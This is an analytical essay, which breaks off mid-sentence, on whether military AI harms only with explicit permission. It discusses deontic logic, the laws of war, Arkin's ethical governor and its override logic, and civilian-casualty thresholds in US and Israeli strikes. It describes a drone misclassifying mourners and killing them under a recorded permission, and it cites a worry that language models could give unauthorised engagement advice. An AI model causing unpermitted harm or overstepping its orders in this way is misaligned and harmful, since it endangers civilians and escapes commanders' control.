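# Does military AI require permission to harm, and how is that permission written?

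## The claim that AI harms only by permission, and the view against it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to translate captured documents, forecast which engine will need repair, and steer weapons towards targets. Steering weapons sets military AI apart from most civilian AI. A company that sells a chatbot tries to keep it from hurting anyone, whereas a soldier may lawfully kill, within rules about whom, when and by what means, and may use a machine to do it. Some people conclude from this contrast that AI in general does harm only where someone has explicitly permitted it. They use war as their example because armies write the permission down.

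In its strongest form, the claim is that AI has no motive to harm, and that harm is something people add to it and can leave out. In an air-defence battery, for example, software turns radar echoes into a track, compares the track with stored patterns and sends a firing signal. The signal reaches a launcher only because engineers connected the software to it and a commander switched the launcher on. States also regulate the launcher's use through law, mission orders, rules about when crews may fire and, often, the approval of a named officer. Without those permissions, the same software would only track aircraft.

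### Three claims and a rival

The thesis combines three claims that can be true or false independently. The authorisation claim is that using AI as a weapon requires someone to deliberately permit harm. The causal claim is that AI causes only harm that someone has permitted. The control claim is that withholding permission is enough to prevent harm.

The authorisation claim can be true while the causal claim is false. If an army's officers sign for every strike, but its air-defence battery shoots down one of the army's own aircraft, nobody signed for that harm. The causal claim can also be true when one party's refusal prevents nothing. If a company refuses to let anyone use its model for weapons, but a ministry holds a copy and allows it, somebody has permitted every death that follows. The control claim follows from the causal claim only if everyone able to give permission withholds it.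 Withholding permission can also prevent harm that nobody has permitted. For example, a weapon might fire on a type of vehicle that nobody had thought about, but would not have fired if someone had put that type on a list of forbidden targets. Finally, an officer who switches on a system believing that it only tracks aircraft, when it also shoots, has put a weapon to use without deliberately permitting any harm.

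According to the rival, design-level view, harm depends on how people build, train, test and distribute a system, so they must address it at those stages as well as in permissions. Someone who holds this view can still agree that orders restrain soldiers. The argument is that a permission covers a class of things, such as hostile aircraft, while a machine works on measurements, and only data, training and thresholds connect the two.

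An invented example shows how much that connection can matter. Suppose a commander permits attacks on military lorries, and a drone's software flags any vehicle whose score passes a threshold. Ten thousand civilian vehicles and fifty military lorries use the road. The software catches 90% of the lorries and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian vehicles, which gives 45 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. An engineer who wants to miss fewer lorries then lowers the threshold, while the commander's permission stays the same. The software now catches 98% of the lorries and wrongly flags 3% of the civilian vehicles. That gives 49 correct flags and 300 wrong ones, so about six in seven flagged vehicles are civilian.

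Laboratory work on machine ethics shows the same dependence. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) surveys attempts to build moral rules into software, including a humanoid robot that the researchers Vanderelst and Winfield fitted with a "consequence engine". Every few seconds, the engine predicted the result of the robot's next action and gave a large negative score to any outcome in which a person came to harm. The scores marked only what the robot should avoid. Nallur judges that a small change in the code, even a typing error that left the program valid, could have completely reversed the robot's priorities. He reports no such accident, but an error of this kind could lead a robot to cause harm that nobody had permitted.

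Defenders of the thesis can reply that somebody chose the threshold and somebody else accepted the drone into service, so people did permit the wrong strikes. Whether the reply works depends on what those people knew. An officer who has read the error figures and fields the drone anyway has accepted those errors. But if the testers measured errors on desert roads and the army flies the drone over a city, nobody has accepted the error rate in the city, because nobody knows it. One could still call that permission, but then people can permit errors they don't know about, and the causal claim no longer helps anyone decide what to do differently.

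### Permission and silence

Much of the dispute turns on what "permitted" means, a question that logicians have worked on for decades. Deontic logic is the logic of duties and permissions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, the standard system takes obligation as its basic notion, written O, and defines permission from it:

P*a* = ¬O¬*a*

Under this definition, an act is permissible if there is no obligation to refrain from it, that is, if it is not prohibited.

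The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, whose work in 1951 launched the modern subject, once accepted that definition but later gave it up. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963), he argued that nobody can list all conceivable acts. New kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change, and at any moment there are many that a lawgiver has never considered. Such acts break no rule, so they can be called permitted in a thin sense, which von Wright named weak permission. Strong permission, the only kind that is itself a norm, exists where the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it, or where the permission follows from other norms the authority has issued.

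A code weakly permits an action *a* if one cannot derive from it an obligation not to do *a* (O¬*a*), and strongly permits *a* if one can derive a permission to do it (P*a*). *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the example of a set of rules that allows people both to have cats and not to have them, and doesn't mention bobcats. The rules strongly permit having a cat but only weakly permit having a bobcat. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) reports that most researchers accept both notions.

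For weapons, explicit permission means a statement by someone with authority that an otherwise forbidden harmful act may be done. This is narrower than strong permission, which von Wright allowed that an authority might give by implication without noticing. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) treats such statements as exceptions to a standing prohibition. One of its examples is Australian credit law, which forbids anyone to engage in credit activities and then lifts the ban for licence holders. A licence to kill, like a licence to lend, makes sense only as an exception to a ban. The causal claim is worth arguing about only if "permitted" means explicitly permitted. If it means weakly permitted, the claim is close to empty, because any harm that nobody had thought to forbid would count as permitted.

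Even an explicit permission is hard to express in formal logic. In standard deontic logic, permission to attack a tank implies permission to attack a tank or an ambulance, because anyone who attacks a tank has attacked a tank or an ambulance. But in ordinary speech, "you may have tea or coffee" means the guest may choose either. If both rules apply, permission to attack tanks implies permission to attack ambulances. Logicians call this the free choice permission paradox. No soldier reasons that way, but a programmer who translates orders into logic has to block the inference.

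A system's default rule determines what it does in cases that no instruction covers. The rule can either forbid everything not permitted or permit everything not forbidden. Suppose an officer's order permits an armed drone to attack tanks and armed pickup trucks on a certain road, and forbids it to attack buses. An ambulance, which the order doesn't mention, drives up. The drone holds its fire if its software forbids whatever the order doesn't permit, but it may attack if the software permits whatever the order doesn't forbid. A programmer's choice about unlisted vehicles can therefore determine whether the people in the ambulance live, and the officer who wrote the order may not know about that choice.

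Von Wright found a problem with the strict default, under which everything not permitted is forbidden. The two-line order gives the drone no permission to attack the ambulance, and no permission to leave it alone either. If both are forbidden, the drone cannot comply whatever it does. The remedy is to narrow the rule to acts, so that the drone must not do anything it has no permission to do, but may refrain. The permissive default needs no such remedy, because an authority can permit both attacking and refraining without contradiction. It is therefore the simpler rule to write, but also the more dangerous one for the ambulance. The narrowed strict rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe. This is often true for an attack drone but often false for an interceptor, which lets the incoming missile through if it does nothing.

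Gaps can come from conflicting instructions as well as missing ones. Governatori and colleagues describe a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter, another requires them to enter in an emergency, and neither rule takes priority. In their system, neither the ban nor the obligation then follows, so the code weakly permits both entering and staying out. A drone ordered to stop every vehicle that nears a bridge, but also to spare medical vehicles, would be in the same position until somebody ranked the orders.

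A human soldier can look to the law as well as the order. Article 21 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that governs attacks in wars between states, protects medical vehicles even if a commander's order leaves them out. Article 1(2) also sets a default for cases the treaty does not cover. Civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, so a gap in the text does not permit harm. Software applies these protections only if engineers build them in. Even then, no default helps an ambulance that the software misidentifies. If a dusty ambulance scores as an armed pickup truck, the drone treats it as a listed target and never applies the rule for unlisted vehicles.

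### The killing that law allows

Intended harm is harm that the attacker aims to cause, such as the death of a gunner whom a crew wants to hit. Incidental harm is harm that the attacker foresees and accepts as a side effect, such as the death of the gunner's neighbour. Unauthorised harm is harm that no one with authority permitted. Friendly fire is usually unauthorised, because the crew had permission to fire but not to hit the people it hit. The US Army appendix *Fratricide Avoidance* defines fratricide as the use of weapons with intent to kill the enemy that results in "unforeseen and unintentional death, injury, or damage" to friendly, neutral or noncombatant personnel.

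These terms classify harm by both intent and authority, so they can overlap. A guard who murders a prisoner, for example, intends the harm but has no authority to cause it. Unauthorised harm is also not always unlawful. If an attacker takes every reasonable step to check that a house is empty, but a family inside is killed, the attacker may not have broken any law.

Killing is a crime with narrow exceptions outside war, but in war the law grants what lawyers call the combatant's privilege. Under Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, members of the armed forces, other than medical staff and chaplains, have the right to take a direct part in hostilities, and a state that captures them may not prosecute them for killings that complied with the law of war. This is the plainest form of explicit permission, but in von Wright's scheme it is only a toleration, the lowest grade of strong permission,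 because the law does not forbid anyone to hinder the soldier, and the enemy may shoot back.

The principle of distinction limits the privilege by requiring attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to aim only at military objectives. The principle of proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b) of Protocol I, forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 57 requires those who plan attacks to apply the same test. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in their study of customary humanitarian law, find that state practice has made the proportionality rule binding in civil wars as well as wars between states. Its customary status matters because the United States has only signed the protocol and Israel has not ratified it, though 175 states had by June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol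 I to the Geneva Conventions*.

The proportionality rule is written as a prohibition. It forbids excessive incidental harm, and no article grants anyone a right to kill civilians. Whether incidental harm that is not excessive is strongly or weakly permitted is arguable, since the drafters plainly considered it but wrote down only the ban. They also gave no figure for what counts as excessive. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the law provides no ready-made table for the calculation, so commanders must judge each attack and call it off if the expected harm is excessive. It adds that using AI to select targets does not change these duties. Some forces have set their own casualty threshold, the number of expected civilian deaths up to which an officer of a given rank may approve a strike.

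In 2020 Nallur thought that no known ethical governor, a module that blocks a system's forbidden actions, could work out whether a response was proportionate. The best-known design, by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, expresses the permission to fire in code. Language models have since become good at stating the rule on proportionality. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military doctrine, and the best model averaged about 95% correct. One sample question describes a target whose destruction will probably kill fifteen civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without judging whether fifteen deaths would be excessive, which is the kind of judgement Nallur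 thought no known governor could make.

The last of these duties is to take precautions. Article 57 obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, to give warning where circumstances allow, and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm will be excessive. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* also cites Article 58, which requires defenders to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. For an automated weapon, several of these duties are engineering requirements. An officer can cancel an attack only if someone has built a means of cancelling it, and can verify a target only with the sensors that the designers chose. Article 36 reflects this by requiring legal review of new weapons before anyone uses them.

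### Orders to fire

Rules of engagement are the orders that set out when, against whom and how armed forces may use force. The Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a manual for American military lawyers, describes them as the commander's tool for regulating force, based on policy as much as on law. They can be stricter than the law, because a government may forbid a lawful target or weapon to limit escalation or influence opinion abroad.

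The American system does not require separate permission for each use of force. No mission order can take away a unit commander's right and obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Hostile intent means the threat of imminent force, and the handbook explains that "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. Higher authority can also declare a force hostile. Soldiers may then attack its members because they belong to it, even if they have done nothing hostile, unless they surrender or are incapacitated by wounds or sickness. One declaration can cover thousands of later shots by soldiers who did not decide who the enemy was.

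Both default rules operate inside this one system. The President, the Secretary of Defense and the senior regional commanders, called combatant commanders, control the permissive measures, under which an operation, tactic or weapon is generally off limits until one of them allows it. The measures left to subordinate commanders are restrictive. The Operational Law Handbook explains that unless somebody has imposed a restrictive measure, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic and reasonable force "without having to get permission first". The handbook describes standing rules issued in 2005, which the US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) still cites. The authorisation claim therefore fits American practice if it means that someone in authority has sent the force to fight, but not if it means that someone has considered each weapon and each use.

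Withholding permission can also cause harm. *Counterair Operations*, the US Air Force's doctrine for gaining control of the air, warns commanders against rules so restrictive that they expose friendly forces to unnecessary risk, and describes airmen who hesitate while they wait for approval from above. This is a problem for the control claim, especially in defence, where refusing to fire may only shift the harm from the attacker to the people under attack.

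In air defence, commanders of missile batteries and fighters set a weapons control status, one word that fixes how freely crews may shoot. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. "Weapons tight" lets them fire at targets they have identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at any target they have not identified as friendly. The step from tight to free changes the default for unidentified aircraft. An airliner with a broken transponder, identified as neither hostile nor friendly, is safe under tight and a possible target under free. The US Air Force notes that commanders may delegate authority over the status down to the tactical level, so a fairly junior officer may make that change. Every status also relies on identification, so where software labels the tracks, the protection an aircraft has under "tight" depends on how well the software tells friend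 from enemy.

### Military work that needs no permission to harm

Much military work falls outside these rules. Translating a manual, scheduling fuel deliveries and predicting when a gearbox will fail harm no one when they go as planned. An officer who introduces AI for these tasks needs a budget and perhaps a security review, but no permission to harm. The thesis is therefore right that AI is not a weapon just because an army uses it. But these tasks can still cause harm when they go wrong, which counts against the causal claim. If AI maintenance software misses a cracked rotor blade and the helicopter crashes, the software's error kills the crew even though nobody had permitted any harm.

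Target analysis lies between such work and weapons. Software of this kind sorts images, intercepted calls or location records and proposes what to attack. It does not release weapons, and a person with authority must still approve the strike. The value of that approval depends on what the person adds. Checking the proposal against separate evidence gives an officer a chance to find grounds for refusal, whereas approving it because the software made it passes on any errors in the software's data or threshold. Johns and colleagues list mission planning and intelligence summaries among the tasks for which defence organisations are exploring language models, and warn of catastrophic outcomes if a model misinterprets the rules of conduct or offers unauthorised advice on engagement. Translation software can play the same role as target analysis, without any change to its code, when an officer uses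 its translation of an intercepted call to choose a house to bomb.

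## Arkin's ethical governor, a permission to fire written in code

Armies usually write permission to fire in orders that soldiers interpret. Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to write that permission in a form a machine could check before every shot. According to Communications of the ACM, he proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 for three years. He spent the first year surveying soldiers, roboticists and policy makers, the second on design and the third on a prototype. His reports and papers from 2007 to 2012 are the clearest attempt to make lethal force depend on explicit permission.

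The project concerned robots with lethal autonomy, which Arkin defined in a chapter for a United Nations series on disarmament as the ability to attack a selected target "without human initiation nor confirmation". The robot would still be under orders, as a soldier is, because a person would give it a mission and it could use lethal force only in support of that mission. In the conclusion of the first long report, the 117-page *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007), Arkin calls his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*).

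### From a proposed attack to a veto

The governor takes its name from the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe it as a bolt-on component between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. The governor intercepts each proposed lethal action and either lets it through or replaces it with a null response, which in the prototype means that the robot continues its mission.

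The governor's rules are called constraints, and each one is either a prohibition or an obligation. A constraint contains a logical condition, a description in English and a switch that turns it on or off. Prohibitions from the law of war are stored in long-term memory, and nobody can change them without two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission are stored in short-term memory and can be prohibitions or obligations. The prototype includes the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" and a prohibition on attacks beyond the mission's boundaries.

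To apply these rules, the governor needs evidence in the same logical form. Perception software assigns each object a class, such as combatant, and a certainty, λ. Before the mission, somebody sets a threshold, τ, for each class. The governor combines the results with maps and mission data to produce statements such as "TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". It rebuilds the whole set of statements every time the robot proposes an action.

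The tests run only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has assumed responsibility. The governor first checks whether the software has identified the target with enough certainty, then checks the prohibitions and finally the obligations. Written with the report's symbols, and with PTF for "permission to fire", the condition for passing the last two tests is:

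PTF(Sᵢ) ⇔ (∀c ∈ CForbidden: ¬c(Sᵢ)) ∧ (∃c ∈ CObligate: c(Sᵢ))

The governor permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. Otherwise, it vetoes the attack and reports the reason. If a prohibition applies because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot calls friendly forces to take a prisoner.

The formula handles missing obligations more safely than missing prohibitions. A robot with no obligations in memory can never fire, because no obligation can be true. But a robot with one obligation and no prohibitions can fire at anything the obligation covers. The design therefore prevents the robot from firing at targets that no obligation covers, but programmers must anticipate every protected person or place that an obligation might cover and write a prohibition for it.

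*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), a companion report, argues that "Permissibility alone is inadequate" and that the robot should use lethal force only where its orders oblige it to. This requirement makes it easier to trace each shot to the person who wrote the order. It also removes the freedom a soldier has to hold fire when permitted to shoot. The robot must fire whenever an attack is both permitted and required by its orders, unless the damage estimate rules the attack out or a person intervenes.

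### Estimating the damage

An attack that passes both tests must also pass a check on collateral damage. The prototype starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position that would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least "carnage", an estimate that combines damage to buildings with civilian, enemy and friendly casualties. If that estimate is too high, the software moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. It blocks the attack if no available weapon brings the estimate low enough.

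The limit on collateral damage depends on how important the target is. Arkin and colleagues rate military necessity from 1 to 5. At level 1, the drone may attack only if it expects no collateral damage. Level 2 allows low damage, and levels 3 and 4 allow medium damage. Level 5 allows high damage, so the table sets no limit there. The researchers call these values purely hypothetical.

One simulation of the governor shows how it searches for a point to release a weapon. A drone finds a small enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The target's necessity is 2. The rule on hospitals excludes any release point from which a bomb would damage the hospital, and the limit on collateral damage excludes any from which it would damage the apartment building. The software then finds a release point for a GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb, that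 spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

The drone also carries Hellfire missiles. In the prototype's invented figures, a Hellfire endangers civilians within 20 feet and is 20% effective against such a convoy, while the bomb endangers civilians within 2,000 feet and is 90% effective. The algorithm tries the bomb first and stops once it finds an acceptable position, so it never checks whether a missile would have spared the taxi. Reversing the search order might therefore change who dies, even if the rules stayed the same.

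The published outline of this algorithm also contains the kind of slip that worried Nallur. It gives a starting value to a variable spelt "MinumumCarnage" and then compares each result with "MinimumCarnage". The slip did no harm in an outline, but some programming languages would accept it and treat the second variable as zero, so the search would never select a release position.

### The people who sign and the people who override

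The companion report describes the responsibility advisor, software that requires the operator to accept the rules before the robot leaves. The operator logs in with a name, a military number and the date of their last training, then picks a mission that a superior has already approved. The advisor shows the mission's obligations one at a time, with news stories that illustrate the ethical issues, and then any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator accepts each one and types their name to take responsibility.

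This is Arkin's answer to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because someone must be responsible for a possible war crime and it would be unjust to blame the commander. Arkin and colleagues reply that responsibility is explicit if the operator has read and accepted every obligation. The design makes the authorisation claim true, since nobody can launch the robot without deliberately permitting harm. But the operator signs for classes of target before the flight and may never see the people the robot attacks.

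To test the advisor, an experimenter played the part of a new user on two missions. One re-enacted footage of an Apache helicopter attack in which the crew shot three men and the pilot was told to kill the one who was wounded. The advisor correctly displayed the duties towards prisoners and the wounded, but the researchers were still running experiments on whether displaying them makes operators follow the law more closely.

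A person can also override the governor during the mission. One operator can stop an attack immediately from the console. Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must send separate coded messages to force an attack that the governor has blocked. The operator must first read and tick off an explanation of each rule the attack would break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against forcing an attack, and suggest it may be wise to leave out the option so that the system can err only on the side of not firing.

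In the code, the override reverses the governor's decision through a logical operation called exclusive OR, so it turns a veto into permission and permission into a veto. This is hazardous if taken literally. Suppose an operator overrides a permission to stop an attack, and a second later the governor detects a hospital and withdraws its own permission. If the override is still on, the final value changes back to permission to fire, although nobody has turned two keys. A stop button that always set the value to false would avoid this, and the researchers describe the emergency stop that way elsewhere in the report.

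### A funeral and a misread mourner

In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that the American military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. Arkin and colleagues turned the event into a simulation in which a drone is allowed to attack groups of enemy soldiers, called musters, inside a marked kill zone. The drone finds a muster in a cemetery, and its control software proposes an attack. The governor confirms that the target is a muster, that the software has identified it and that it is inside the kill zone. But the muster is also close to a cultural landmark, so attacking it would violate a prohibition, and the governor blocks the attack.

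The veto depends on the place, and none of the rules in the simulation mentions funerals or mourners. Suppose a procession of civilians is walking to the cemetery along an open road, inside the kill zone but far from any landmark. If the software classifies them correctly, the drone has no target. The last column of the table changes one input, so that the software misclassifies the mourners as fighters with a certainty above the threshold.

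| Test | Fighters in the cemetery (published) | Mourners on the road, read correctly (invented) | Mourners on the road, misread as fighters (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the software identified an enemy target? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is any prohibition true? | Yes, near a landmark | Not reached | No |
| Is any obligation true? | Not reached | Not reached | Yes, engage musters |
| Expected civilian deaths | Not reached | Not reached | None |
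| Result | Hold fire | Hold fire | Fire |

Every rule in the last column is correct and the governor applies it correctly, but the drone still kills the mourners. The damage estimate doesn't prevent this, because it relies on the same classification and counts the mourners as combatants. A soldier might notice the coffin, but the governor has only the statements that its evidence software produces. The operator permitted attacks only on enemy soldiers, so the deaths are unauthorised harm, even though the log records a permission for the shot.

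### What the rules leave open

Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the governor depends on a classification it does not perform. They call it "a major assumption of this research" that machines can tell targets apart accurately despite the fog of war. They reply that this will eventually be possible, and that the governor is meant to act on the information once other software supplies it. A drone could also manoeuvre to get a better look when the classification is uncertain. That would not help the mourners, because the software misclassifies them with high confidence. Briggs's *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* focuses on this connection between low-level perception and the inputs to ethical reasoning.

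The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine whose behaviour changes in ways its operator cannot predict. Arkin and colleagues respond by keeping opaque machine learning out of the ethical components. One of these components, the ethical adaptor, may change the constraints, but only between missions and only if the operator is told what has changed. The restriction on learning does not cover the perception software, so a classifier that learned from examples could still pass the governor errors that nobody can inspect.

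Proportionality raises a different difficulty because the law gives no figure for excessive harm. Arkin relies on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires soldiers not to intend civilian deaths and also to try to reduce them, even at some sacrifice. A computer can help apply this principle by comparing more weapons and release points than a soldier normally would. The comparison doesn't determine how many deaths are too many, so the prototype takes that limit from the table of hypothetical values. Arkin and colleagues describe their constraints as a proof of concept that may not capture everything a battlefield requires.

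The governor decides between conflicting duties by treating prohibitions as inviolable. At the funeral, the orders oblige the drone to attack and the law forbids it, so the governor holds fire. It can always comply with its prohibitions this way, because they restrict only lethal acts. The moral conflict remains when holding fire lets people die. If gunmen on a hospital roof are shooting at villagers, the rule on hospitals stops the drone from helping. Arkin would leave such cases to people, following Walzer's view that leaders may override the laws of war only in the face of "imminent catastrophe". But the villagers may be killed before two people can read the explanations and send their codes.

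The hospital case also shows how a coded rule can lose its exceptions. The prototype's constraint states that civilian hospitals may "in no circumstances" be the object of attack, which follows Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention. Article 19 adds that a hospital can lose its protection if someone uses it to harm the enemy and ignores a warning to stop. Schieman argues that following the law means recognising different types of rule in a loose hierarchy and reconciling them with countless other rules and cases. Arkin was more optimistic, telling Weng in an interview that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". Article 18 is explicit, but a programmer who relies on it alone will get the law wrong by leaving out the exception in Article 19.

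Turning a rule into code can also change what it covers. The English text of the landmark constraint forbids attacks on cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. Its logical condition forbids attacks on targets near a landmark, and the researchers decided that a cemetery counts as one. Someone also had to define "near". These choices made the drone more cautious than the text required, but others could have made it less cautious, and an officer who read only the English text would not know which choices had been made.

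### Machines and frightened soldiers

Arkin measured his machines against how soldiers actually behave. He told the *New York Times* in 2008 that his "research hypothesis" was that intelligent robots can behave more ethically in battle than humans currently can, and he set out the full argument in his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*.

The main reason is fear. Soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence, and Arkin and colleagues point out that a robot never needs to. It can hold fire until the target is certain, even if it is destroyed while waiting, so its designers can program it to put civilian lives above its own survival. Arkin and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee designers will do so, but argue that an ethical system must have this capability. They also hold that a robot should refuse an unlawful order.

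This argument is strongest for a drone flying alone. The researchers accept that a robot might also defend soldiers under attack, when waiting puts human lives at risk, as it does for a frightened guard. They also have not tested how the governor compares with soldiers. Its published demonstrations are two simulated missions with invented weapon data and no human pilots.

The argument still has supporters. Wood (2025) regards modern autonomous weapons, despite their "very real limitations", as a further step towards less brutal warfare. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, grants that the case for letting machines choose targets in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged. He still considers such weapons unethical, even if their record is better than soldiers', because he thinks the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants rests on more than how many people survive.

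### From a veto to a test score

When *Communications of the ACM* described the project, it was unclear whether the Pentagon would use the governor. The idea of checking a robot's plans against written rules has survived in other forms. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) extends to machines the frameworks that the American military already uses to keep people within doctrine and ethics. Brutzman and his colleagues express missions in a command language for autonomous vehicles, and they want the plans to remain intelligible to people so that someone can be responsible and liable for them. Arkin, with Ulam and Wagner, argued that robots that look after children or elderly people also need moral standards.

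Some fifteen years after the governor, Arkin returned to weapons with a different method. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which he wrote with Wagner and other colleagues, proposes scoring a weapon before anyone deploys it. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded the paper, and two of its authors work for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mark improvements on that minimum. Letters show abilities beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately reducing civilian harm.

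One letter stands for help with what the researchers call the soldier's dilemma, in which every choice leads to a poor outcome. Their example is a child soldier who is openly hostile. The law may allow shooting the child, but the researchers ask whether there is an alternative. The original governor had no step for considering alternatives, because a robot obliged by its orders to attack could hold back only if a prohibition, the damage estimate or a person stopped it.

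The paper reuses the convoy, the hospital and the taxi as a test that software can repeat in many variations. The score would combine the difficulty of the mission, the weapon's design and testing history, and its behaviour in simulation. The researchers were still developing the method and reported no scores for any weapon. Their planned tests would measure how the weapon reasons about its targets and also how well it senses them, which the governor's design had taken for granted.

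## Civilian-casualty limits in Israeli strikes on Gaza

Arkin's prototype took its limits on collateral damage from a table of hypothetical values, but the American and Israeli armed forces have used real limits. Before a planned air strike, officers estimate how many civilians it will kill. If the estimate is above a set threshold, they must ask a superior for approval, so the threshold serves as a numerical permission to harm. In October 2023 the Israeli military raised its threshold for strikes on Gaza. It also relied on software that, according to Israeli officers, proposed targets faster than anyone could properly check them.

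### How officers estimate deaths

The American method is the better documented of the two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) sets out five levels of analysis. An analyst confirms the target and draws a hazard area around it, large enough to cover both the warhead's reach and the weapon's likely error. If no civilians or protected buildings lie inside, the analyst rates the risk low and stops. Otherwise the analyst goes up a level and tries to shrink the area, for example by setting the fuse so that the bomb explodes inside the building or underground. At the first three levels, a person in summer clothes standing in the open outside the area should have less than a 10% chance of a serious or fatal wound from the warhead's fragments. At the fifth level, the analyst estimates casualties from population density.

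The Joint Chiefs caution that the method is "not an exact science". It assumes weapons work as designed, and it leaves out people driving or walking past. The Pentagon has since revised the 2009 edition, but a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still includes the method and a worksheet for estimating casualties.

The estimate doesn't determine how many deaths are acceptable. For some years, American rules of engagement set that limit with a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". The trade newspaper Defense Daily traces the value to 7 October 2001, when a drone crew found Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, but a military lawyer blocked the strike because nobody could prove that the four people near him were not civilians. US Central Command then held a conference to set limits in advance. With a value of six, a commander could strike a target with four bystanders without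 asking for approval. Above the value, the commander had to ask a higher authority, in some cases the defence secretary or the president. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003, and typically zero for a low-level commander in the later campaign against Islamic State.

Peter Gersten, a retired air force officer who helped run that campaign, told Defense Daily that he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin to ask for a value of 15. Austin always told him to do what he thought best. By Gersten's account, the threshold shifted responsibility to a more senior officer but did not stop any of those strikes. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, thinks low values still protect civilians because they make distant commanders think about them. The Pentagon dropped the values in 2018 and called them neither effective nor useful. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of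 Iraq, said the Pentagon also did not compare expected deaths with actual ones, so it could not know whether its estimates were any good.

### The orders of October 2023

Israeli military protocol had four levels of risk, allowing zero, five, ten or twenty civilian deaths in a strike. In earlier wars, according to the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five deaths, but only rarely ten or more. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas-led attackers had killed up to 1,200 people in Israel and seized about 250, the military leadership made the highest level standard. Mid-ranking officers could now risk killing twenty civilians in each strike, even when the target was a lowest-ranking fighter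 at home with his family.

The evidence for this order is comparatively strong. Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers who knew their contents. A senior officer said anonymously that the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel's existence was at stake.

Strikes expected to endanger more civilians needed approval from higher ranks. Senior generals, and sometimes politicians, approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that they expected to endanger more than 100 civilians. In an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, an intelligence officer put the number at about 300 for the strike on Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander.

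A limit on the civilian deaths expected from each strike does not limit the total. Suppose officers plan 100 strikes and expect 15 civilian deaths from each. Every strike is within a limit of 20, but the expected toll is 1,500. On the evening of 8 October, the Israeli leadership also set a daily limit, with an order that allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day. That would have allowed only 33 of the hypothetical strikes per day. Officials described the order as a precaution, although Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that officers might have read it as a quota to fill. The leadership removed the daily limit two days later.

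On 5 November the Israeli military tightened its limit per strike, requiring officers to get special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in attacks on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. By late January 2024 the requirement covered nearly all strikes that would endanger more than ten civilians, except those on the most senior commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most other strikes.

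### Counting residents by their phones

Officers apply a threshold to an estimate, and more people may die than they estimated. For important targets, Israeli officers sometimes hacked a phone to hear who was near it, or traced the phones of a building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. They often lacked the time to do this for low-ranking militants. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the Times that officers routinely used a simpler model instead. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels, to estimate what share of the residents remained. Officers then typically assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector:

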